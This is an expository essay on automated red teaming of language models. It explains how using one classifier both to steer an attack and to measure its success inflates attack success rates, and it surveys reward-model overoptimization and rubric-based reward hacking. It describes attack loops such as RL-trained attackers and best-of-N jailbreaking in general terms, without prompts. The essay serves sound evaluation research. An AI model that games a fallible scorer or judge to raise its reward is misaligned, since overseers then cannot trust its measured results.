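# When the same classifier serves as attack objective and as success metric

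## How a scorer comes to steer an attack and report its result

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output, so that its developers learn of weaknesses before anyone exploits them. People can do this by hand, writing prompts and reading the replies. In automated red teaming, a program, often a second language model, writes the prompts and sends them to the target model, the one under attack. Another program, the scorer, labels or rates the replies for harm. Some scorers are classifiers, which output a label or a probability of harm. Others are judges, which are language models that researchers have prompted or fine-tuned to decide whether a reply counts as harmful.

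The headline result of such a test is usually an attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, which they call behaviors. For one behavior $y$ and test cases $x_1, \ldots, x_N$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the target model's reply to the $i$-th test case and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply carries out the behavior and 0 if it does not. An ASR is an average of a scorer's verdicts. If the classifier returns 1 for 84 replies out of 200, the ASR is 42%, whatever a person would have made of those 84.

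Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, pull apart two things that are easy to run together here. They write $s$ for the true criterion of success, for instance what an expert applying a company's policy would decide, and $J$ for the judge that stands in for it. Readers want to know how often replies meet $s$. The published figure is how often $J$ returns 1. (They add that papers count success differently, some crediting a request if any one of hundreds of attempts gets through, which raises the rate by itself.)

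### Where the scorer sits in an attack

A scorer can supply the reward for training an attacker that is itself a language model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, the scorer rates the reply, and the training algorithm shifts the attacker's weights toward prompts whose replies rated well. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop, built to test the filters around language models in financial services. In each round the attacker wrote 12 attacks for each of 4 goals. The scorer, which was a language-model judge for some targets, gave every reply a compliance score between 0 and 1, and the reward was one minus that score. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the judge follows a rubric that another model wrote for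 each goal. In one version the judge is the same model that is under attack.

An attack can also use a scorer to choose among candidates, without training an attacker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a statistical model to the classifier scores of past test cases, used it to predict which untried inputs would score highest, and tried those next, with a penalty for inputs too similar to earlier finds. A simpler attack that Chouldechova and colleagues examined draws 392 replies to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. A search that stops at the first reply the scorer accepts also uses the scorer to select its result.

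Or the scorer may only grade: it reads the finished outputs once the search is over, and its verdicts go into the formula above.

Scoring is circular when the scorer that grades the outputs also supplied the reward or chose the candidates. Lee and colleagues' set-up is circular in this sense, since a test case counts as positive when the classifier's score exceeds zero, and the search tries to raise that same score. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) evolve prompts under a single judge, the small open model Qwen3-8B. They use its ratings to steer the search, stop the search when it accepts a reply, and calculate the published ASR from its verdicts. That ASR is 100% on all 36 target models. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that when the judge wrongly accepts a reply, the behavior is recorded as solved and the search never returns to it, so the judge's errors accumulate in the result instead of averaging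 out.

Some designs only partly separate the two roles. In *Value Probes* (2026), which searches by keeping several promising conversations alive, one judge call can guide the search and another scores the finished runs, with different instructions but the same user message. *ARES* (2026), which repairs models as well as attacking them, uses its judge to find weaknesses and then keeps it out of the final optimization. The 392-reply attack had a separate scorer for selection. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of it, the ASR was only modestly lower with the separate scorer than with the judge doing both jobs. This comparison cannot show what a really independent selector would have changed, because the attack's designers had trained the two scorers in the same way, on different samples from one distribution, so they probably share many mistakes.

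### The classifier of 2022

The same classifier has served as both attack objective and success metric since the start of the field. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. For the scorer, they fine-tuned a much smaller Gopher model on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots. A reply counted as offensive if this classifier gave it at least a 0.5 probability of being offensive. The classifier was right on 84.5% of the dataset's own examples.

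The attacker first generated 500,000 questions with no examples to imitate, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Showing the attacker questions whose replies the classifier had marked offensive raised the rate to 7.7%, and fine-tuning it on such questions raised the rate to 8.7%. In reinforcement learning, the reward was $-\log(1 - r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, so the reward rises steeply as $r$ approaches 1. A penalty kept the attacker close to its starting point, and with the weakest penalty tested, the rate reached 42.3%. Questions written by human adversaries had a rate of 11.7% on the same measure.

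By then the questions had lost most of their variety. About 78% contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The share of distinct three-word sequences had dropped from 70.5% to 23.3%.

The 42.3% alone doesn't show how much of the result is due to the chatbot and how much to the classifier. A chatbot that imagines being invisible may well say something nasty, and in one reply the paper prints, it wants invisibility to spy on people. In another, it wants to "get away with all sorts of stuff", and readers could differ over whether that is offensive. Perez and colleagues had also found their classifier relying on a shortcut. The human adversary always spoke first in its training data, so it had learned that odd-numbered turns tend to be offensive, and it flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's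 replies. Adding "Hello" before each question moved the question to an even turn and removed the excess. That fix concerned the questions, not the replies behind the 42.3%, but the shortcut is the kind of error that an attacker trained on the classifier's score could have exploited. Where a classifier produces many false alarms, Perez and colleagues advised treating flagged replies as candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

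*No Offense Taken* (2023) used the same method with a far smaller attacker, based on GPT-2 Large, and again based the reward on a classifier's probability of offensiveness. The rate of offensive replies rose from 1.67% with no examples to 42.05% after fine-tuning on successful questions, and then to 68.91% after reinforcement learning.

### Why one scorer took on both jobs

The most obvious reason to use a classifier is that human scoring takes too long. A person who needed ten seconds per reply would have spent about 1,400 hours on Perez and colleagues' first batch alone. The red-teaming dataset described on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page holds 38,961 attacks, less than a tenth of that batch. Reinforcement learning makes human scoring even less practical, because the attacker needs a score for every attempt before it can take its next step, and no team of readers could keep up. Once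 a classifier has scored every reply during the search, those scores can be reported with no extra work.

The need for comparable results also favored a shared grader. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and showed that changing how many tokens the target model generates could change an ASR by up to 30%. They therefore ran 18 attack methods and 33 models and defenses through one pipeline with common grading. A shared public grader lets readers compare results across papers, but it also gives every later attacker an objective to optimize against. Mazeika and colleagues called for held-out classifiers to address this danger.

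### Harm found, or mistakes found

A steered search that ends with a high ASR may have found inputs that make the target model produce harmful replies, or inputs whose harmless replies the scorer labels harmful. Optimization pushes toward both because a mistaken "harmful" label earns the same reward as a correct one.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, report an early case of an attack exploiting its classifier's mistakes. To find prompts that made a version of GPT-3 state falsehoods, they trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and rewarded an attacker for replies that the classifier labeled false. The share labeled false rose from 61% to 95%, but the replies tended to be toxic text about violent events that made no claim either way, and they had no apparent tendency to be untrue. With a second classifier, trained on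 human labels of GPT-3's own statements and given a "neither" category, the rate rose from 30% to 74% and the replies turned to political misinformation. That rise is more believable, though the 74% was measured with the same classifier that supplied the reward, and the evidence for the rise comes from reading samples.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports the opposite result. People labeled outputs that the judge steering the attack had accepted, and correcting the success rate with these labels lowered it. The optimized attack still clearly beat the method it started from. An attack's measured success can therefore include both real successes and judge errors, and the proportion matters.

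Measuring the proportion takes a few terms, and a real set of counts makes them easier to hold on to. *ATTCK-R* (2026) uses a judge both to guide a long conversational attack and to decide whether it succeeded, and compares that judge with human annotators on 279 cases:

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 104 | 15 | 119 |
| Judge: no violation | 18 | 142 | 160 |
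| Total | 122 | 157 | 279 |

The 15 are false positives, which the judge labeled harmful but are harmless by the human standard. Precision is the share of the judge's positives that are harmful by the human standard, here 104 of 119, or 87%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge labeled harmful, here 15 of 157, or 9.6%. (The paper's error analysis gives this rate as 0.12, which doesn't match its counts.) In a human audit, people check a scorer by labeling cases under a written standard. A held-out scorer is the cheaper substitute, a classifier or judge that played no part in the search and only grades its results.

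The written standard matters as much as the people. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) had one jury of models grade attacks on six target models in two ways. The ASR was between 97.6% and 100% when a reply needed to pass only one critical checklist item, and between 66.7% and 78.6% when it had to pass all of them. Precision also depends on the wording. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a judge ensemble reached 66.5% precision on 1,100 human-labeled pairs under a rubric that confused discussing a harmful topic with helping someone do harm, and 91.3% after the researchers rewrote the rubric. Those pairs came from public benchmarks, but AutoRISE's own search uses only the ensemble's reward and may find kinds of replies that the benchmarks lack, so the ensemble may not be as precise on the replies it finds.

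To distinguish real harm from the scorer's mistakes, an auditor would need to review accepted replies from before and after the steering, mixed together and with the verdicts hidden. Suppose the ASR rises from 4% to 42%. If precision stays at 87%, confirmed harmful replies rise from about 3.5 per hundred to about 36, so the attack did produce more harm. If precision falls to 8%, they stay at about 3.4 per hundred, and the whole gain consists of the scorer's errors. Multiplying ASR by precision gives the rate of confirmed harm, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects published rates in this way. The audit should also include a sample of rejected replies, in case the scorer missed harm before the steering and caught it afterwards.

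Checking results with a second scorer is less expensive but rougher. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model served as both attacker and judge, and GPT-5.4 confirmed 60 of its 65 successes when it judged the stored transcripts again. Agreement was lower for Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of a sample of 237 replies that Qwen3-8B had accepted. They describe Qwen3-8B as the stricter of the two, but their table of counts shows the reverse. Neither comparison establishes which replies were harmful, because GPT-4 may be wrong about some of the 54, and a reply that misleads one language model can mislead another.

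Reading the transcripts can settle individual cases. Liu and colleagues selected 274 wins in which the judge's written reasons suggested that it had credited the wrong objective. One of the researchers read all 274 and found that none had achieved the attack's intended objective. Because they chose these cases for looking wrong, the count does not give an error rate. They also warn that a grader's mistake does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it; a search can collect a scorer's mistakes without learning anything about them.

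## What selection by a fallible scorer does to a success rate

The number of mistakes that a search collects depends on how often the scorer errs and on how many tries the search gets. Suppose the target model never gives a harmful reply to a certain behavior, and the scorer wrongly accepts a harmless reply with probability $f$. It correctly rejects one reply with probability $1-f$. If its errors on different replies are independent, it correctly rejects all of $K$ replies with probability $(1-f)^K$, so

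$$P(\text{at least one false success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-f)^K$$

For $f = 0.5\%$ this comes to 0.5% with one try, 39% with 100 tries and 99% with 1,000. With 1,000 tries, a benchmark that counts a behavior as broken once any reply passes would report an ASR of 99% for a model that gave no harmful replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation in an appendix for an assumed error rate of 1% and 50 tries, and gets 39.5%. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.)

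Independence is a strong assumption because a scorer's errors usually have a cause, such as an alarming topic, and so cluster on certain behaviors. If the scorer erred on every attempt for 0.5% of behaviors and never for the others, the ASR would stay at 0.5% however many attempts the search made. For a given average error rate, clustering can only lower the ASR, so the formula gives an upper bound for random sampling.

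Truly harmful replies accumulate over repeated tries in the same way. A model that complies on 1% of tries will comply at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time, so a high ASR after many tries isn't suspicious in itself. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the small open model Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, all three scoring methods gave an ASR of zero. With 100 replies per request, a keyword check that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, a judge built on Qwen3 gave 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. The extra tries produced real compliance, but they also gave the keyword check many more chances to be wrong.

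### How many accepted outputs are real

Now let the model produce a harmful output on a fraction $h$ of tries, and let the scorer accept harmful outputs with probability $r$, its recall. Each try ends the search with a real success with probability $hr$, and with a false one with probability $(1-h)f$. The precision of the first accepted output is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{hr}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

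Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of $f = 0.5\%$. Each try then has a 0.09% chance of producing a harmful output that the classifier accepts and a 0.4995% chance of producing a harmless one that it accepts, so only about 15% of accepted outputs are harmful. A longer search gets an accepted output for more behaviors, but this share does not depend on the number of tries, $K$, because every try is a fresh draw with the same odds.

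The harm rate, on the other hand, matters a great deal. With the same scorer:

| Harmful outputs per try | Reported ASR, 100 tries | Reported ASR, 1,000 tries | Accepted outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 75% | 100% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 99.7% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 40% | 99.4% | 2% |

After 1,000 tries, the four models look almost equally easy to break, even though one produces harmful output a thousand times as often as another. The success rate is most inflated for the safest model.

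Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a ceiling of this kind in programming. They took solutions that passed a benchmark's own short set of tests and ran them through a much larger set. The passing solutions of weaker models failed the larger set more often, so much so that a weak model with unlimited tries could still do worse than a strong model with one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on three programming benchmarks. A well-defended target model is like the weak model in these studies because it rarely produces the output the attacker is searching for. Stroebl and colleagues add that they would never have seen the gap if the short tests had both selected and graded the solutions.

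Precision doesn't depend on the length of the search for any single behavior, but it can fall across a set of behaviors because the easy ones leave the search early. Stroebl and colleagues model this with easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put the chance of a correct solution at 87% per try on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, with tests that pass a quarter of the wrong solutions. Their formulas imply that a solution accepted on the first try is correct 84% of the time, and one accepted on the third try only 42% of the time, because by then 97% of the remaining tasks are hard. The share of false positives also rose in their data, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gently for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain.

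In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked for this effect in mathematics by having experts re-examine answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the answers to problems that had taken the model two attempts, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight. If red teaming behaves likewise, the successes that a search adds late, on the behaviors that are hardest to elicit, deserve the most doubt.

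### When the search moves toward the errors

All of this assumes passive selection, in which the scorer determines when the search stops but not what it tries next. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) describe such an attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. It makes random changes to a request, such as shuffled letters or odd capitals, until a judge accepts a reply or 10,000 tries have passed. No try depends on the score of an earlier one, so the error rate on each behavior stays constant.

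In a directed search, earlier scores determine later tries, so $f$ itself can rise. Suppose the scorer mislabels one kind of harmless reply half the time and makes no mistakes on the rest. If that kind makes up 1% of the harmless replies, $f$ is 0.5%. An attacker rewarded for accepted replies will drift toward prompts that produce that kind. Once it makes up 40% of the harmless replies, $f$ is 20%, even though the scorer hasn't changed.

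Random sampling finds harm and scorer errors in proportion to how common each is, while a directed search favors whatever the scorer accepts most reliably, even if it was initially very rare. Suppose the best prompts for eliciting real harm succeed on 5% of tries, while a few odd prompts draw a harmless reply that the scorer accepts half the time. An attacker that fully optimizes acceptance will settle on the odd prompts, for an ASR of 50% and a precision of zero. If some prompts drew real harm on 80% of tries, the same training would lead to those instead, and precision would be high. Directed search can therefore yield a precision below the 15% above, or much higher. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's worst error is easier to exploit than the target model's worst weakness, which can't be calculated from average error rates.

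*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) draws the same distinction on theoretical grounds. Its statistical model of repeated sampling is fitted to at most 100 random variations of each prompt and predicts the success rate at 10,000. The paper excludes attacks that revise a prompt step by step, because the model assumes that every variation is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the ranking of two attacks can also reverse when the scorer's error rate differs between their outputs. If recall is 90% for both, an attack that produces real harm on 20% of tries, with false positives on 2% of the harmless remainder, gets an ASR of 19.6%. An attack that produces real harm on only 10% of tries, but whose optimization has raised its false-positive rate to 20%, gets 27%.

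### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Many scorers return a grade instead of a yes or no, and some attacks keep whichever output has the highest grade. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this kind of selection in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

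The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their own simulation, it is 0.54 when those values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. In red teaming, the highest score therefore overstates harm most when the candidates hardly differ in harm, for example when they are all refusals in different words.

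Goodhart's law is the wider principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens. In the regressional form, the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise,

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

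and selecting for a high $M$ selects for high noise as well as a high $G$. No inexact measure escapes this. It is the optimizer's curse again, and it covers passive selection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, with Bayesian statistics, and Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy: pull each estimate back toward what one would have expected beforehand, and pull harder on the noisier ones.

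That remedy relies on the errors among the selected outputs resembling the errors that someone measured earlier. In the extremal form of Goodhart's law they don't, because selection has pushed into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In the adversarial form, a second agent with goals of its own causes the breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one variant that fits a trained attacker closely. A regulator rewards an agent according to a measure, the agent selects for that measure, and its selection makes the regressional or extremal error worse. Here the researcher is the regulator, the attacker is the agent and the scorer supplies the measure. The attacker needs no idea that the scorer exists, let alone a plan to deceive it. (Usage varies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) keeps the word "adversarial" for active manipulation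 of the measure, and considers the models in its own experiments too weak for that.)

### Why accuracy on a test set does not carry over

A scorer's accuracy is usually measured on a fixed set of labeled examples. On a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, the scorer from the table above classifies about 95% of outputs correctly, and its precision, the share of accepted outputs that are harmful, is 99.4%. In a search where one output in a thousand is harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 15%. The drop is entirely due to the rarity of harmful outputs, and anyone who knew the scorer's two error rates and the share of outputs that are harmful could correct for it.

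Knowing $f$ well enough is harder, because test sets of ordinary size cannot rule out the small error rates that make a long search unreliable. Suppose a scorer makes no mistakes on 1,000 harmless test outputs. At 95% confidence, that result still allows an error rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, and with independent errors, a search with 1,000 tries per behavior would report false successes on 95% of behaviors.

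There is also the matter of where on the scale the errors lie. A scorer that gives grades has a different recall and false-positive rate at each cut-off, and the line through these pairs is its ROC curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of two kinds of selection on any given problem: sampling until the scorer accepts, and best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Rearranging the precision formula shows why for the simpler case:

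$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{r}{f}$$

The odds that an accepted output is a real success equal the odds before scoring multiplied by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. Under best-of-n, a larger $n$ acts like a stricter cut-off, so the relevant ratio is the one among the very highest scores. Few test examples score that high, so overall accuracy barely reflects how the scorer performs on them. A scorer can be good on average and still give its highest scores to a particular kind of harmless text.

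Directed search also shifts $f$, and no fixed test set can measure that shift in advance, because the outputs that matter don't exist until someone runs the attack. *Embedded Agency* makes the general point that typical outputs avoid the extremal problem and that heavy optimization leads away from typical outputs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate the whole procedure of selecting and counting, as well as the scorer's verdicts on single replies.

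### What a second scorer can repair

How much it helps to regrade the accepted outputs with a held-out scorer depends on whether the two scorers make the same mistakes. In the earlier case, 15% of accepted outputs were actually harmful. If the second scorer has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent, it will confirm 14% of the accepted outputs, and 97% of those will be harmful. If it instead repeats half of the first scorer's mistakes, it will confirm 56%, and only a quarter of those will be harmful. Readers might well take that 56% agreement as reassurance that the first scorer was reliable.

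The study by Rao and colleagues suggests how large the overlap can be. They gave the answers that their experts had checked to two language-model judges. On the problems that had needed five to eight attempts, the experts rejected 49% of the accepted answers, while one judge rejected 24% and the other 13%. Even if all these rejections were correct, the stricter judge passed at least half of the answers that the experts considered false, and the more lenient one passed about three quarters. The judges missed these errors although neither had played a part in selecting the answers. These were mathematical solutions, and harm may be easier or harder to recognize. Asking the same judge again is likely to help even less. For this reason, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* treats repeated calls to one verifier as correlated instead of counting each as new evidence.

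Even perfect regrading would understate how often the attack can succeed, because the search stopped at the first output the original scorer accepted. Nguyen and colleagues note that stopping on one evaluator's verdict can change which replies another evaluator assesses. In the running example with 1,000 tries, a perfect grader would confirm real harm for 15% of behaviors. Running all 1,000 tries would have produced at least one harmful output for 63% of behaviors, but for most of those, a false alarm ended the search before it reached one. The reported 99.7% is far too high, and the regraded 15% far too low, as an estimate of how often 1,000 tries can break the model.

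Regrading also cannot raise the success rate, because outputs that the first scorer rejected never reach the second. To find the rate that the second scorer would have given, researchers have to save all the outputs and keep sampling after the first acceptance, or resume the search whenever the second scorer rejects an output that the first accepted. With the numbers above, a person who dismissed each false alarm and resumed the search would confirm harm for 59% of behaviors, after reading an average of about three false alarms per behavior.

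Hughes and colleagues ran into this problem. They added stopping rules to make false positives less likely, then read every reply the judge had flagged and removed the false positives that remained. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the corrected success rate leveled off after many tries. They attribute this plateau to the reclassified cases, where the search had already stopped, and say the plateau wrongly suggests a limit to the attack.

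### When a higher score does mean more harm

Much of what a long search finds can still be real, even when the scorer is fallible. With the poor scorer of the running example, the share of behaviors with a confirmed harmful output rises from about 0.1% after one try to 15% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues' hand-checked success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% with 100 tries and 78% with 10,000, compared with 0.6% for a single unaltered request.

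For graded scores, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If harm and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in harm, so raising the score still raises harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error, for different error distributions. Normal errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. The measure and the goal then become negatively correlated among the top values, where higher scores tend to mean less harm. Researchers have measured reward curves to find out which case a particular scorer resembles.

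False negatives work in the opposite direction. With one try per behavior, the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give for the reported rate is, in the notation used here,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = hr + (1-h)f$$

which falls below the true rate $h$ whenever the harm that the scorer misses, $h(1-r)$, exceeds its false alarms, $(1-h)f$. A model that complies on 20% of tries would get an ASR of only 12.4% from a scorer with 60% recall and an $f$ of 0.5%. Repetition mostly cures this, because the scorer has to catch only one harmful reply: after 20 tries per behavior the same scorer would report 93%, against a true 99%. As Stroebl and colleagues observe of verifiers in general, one can make up for wrongly rejected solutions by generating more. Extra tries thus dilute false negatives while they pile up false positives, which is why long searches tend to overstate harm and single-try tests may understate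 it.

Repetition doesn't help with harm that a scorer never flags. In a blind human audit by Biroli, 3% of the replies that two judges had both passed as safe were harmful, and passed replies vastly outnumbered flagged ones. Steering makes this problem worse, because it doesn't push an attack toward kinds of harm that don't raise its score.

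## Experiments on optimizing language models against reward models

The calculations so far had to assume how often a scorer errs. To measure how its errors grow under optimization, researchers need a second score that the search never uses. The best-controlled experiments with such a score come from ordinary language model training, not red teaming. There, a reward model learns from pairs of replies to predict which one people would prefer, then scores the replies of the model being trained, called the policy. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and a separate gold reward stands for what people actually want. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall.

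### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set the standard design for these experiments. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

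They optimized in two ways: by best-of-n selection on the proxy score, which leaves the policy's weights alone, and by reinforcement learning, which changes them. To measure how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one, they used the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

The fraction is how many times more likely the reply $y$ is after optimization than before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this fraction over replies from the optimized policy. It is zero if optimization hasn't changed the policy, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

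For best-of-n, the divergence follows from $n$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's replies that score below a given reply. Before selection, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes a reply $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning replies gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

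For $n = 100$ the divergence is $4.61 - 0.99 = 3.62$ nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted their curves as functions of its square root, $d$, which is 1.90 here.

| Replies drawn ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Drawing 600 times as many replies, 60,000 instead of 100, doesn't even double $d$. On this scale, best-of-n is a gentle form of optimization.

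The gain in gold reward over the initial policy followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1.0 when $n$ is about 150. By $n = 60{,}000$ it has dropped to 0.66, although the proxy score of the chosen replies has kept rising. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance.

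Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 before running the experiment up to 60,000. The formula still held, so unlike most fitted curves, it predicted results that were not used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

The fall in gold reward is also evidence about how a scorer's errors are distributed. Independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the rise in gold reward, so the proxy's errors must have been of a more harmful kind. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization reaches replies unlike any in the proxy's training data.

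Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat chance. Using four times as much data made a clear difference, whereas training on the same data four times had no effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

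A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments it worked like stopping early. At any given divergence, the policy had the same gold score with or without the penalty, and its proxy score was higher with it, so the gap between the two scores widened. (The result may depend on the training settings, as Gao and colleagues warn.)

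Their formula also suggests that retraining the proxy on fresh labels could raise the final gold reward. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the reward rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same across stages and the distances add up. Retraining would then reduce the loss from unfamiliar replies but not the loss from ordinary noise.

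The gold model is itself a reward model, with its own errors about what people want, and the proxies were trained on its labels. The experiment therefore measures only a proxy's errors relative to the gold model.

### How many comparisons the proxy needs

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain $\Delta$ in gold reward then obeys

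$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $p$ is the fraction of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, more optimization raises the ceiling. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise it, and very slowly: doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the original number.

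To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000, drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the data for this proxy can't separate the two curves. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained around 95% of the variation after they added noise that flipped a third of the preference labels.

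The theory gives a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't explain why gold reward falls. The experiments also used no trained policy or human labels. Every reply came from one fixed model, and selection only chose among the replies or reweighted them.

### Rubrics checked by a panel of judges

By 2026, much of this research had moved from reward models to language-model judges. Some of these judges apply a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge considers met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. (Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting its flaws.) One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger judges from different model families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and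 Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the same replies under the same rubrics and had no influence on training.

When the weak model GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the criteria it newly credited. Measured every 25 training steps, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On replies from the untrained policy, the same judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and only 10.3% of all its verdicts wrongly credited a criterion. From those figures, it would have been hard to predict that most of the criteria it newly credited late in training would be wrongly credited.

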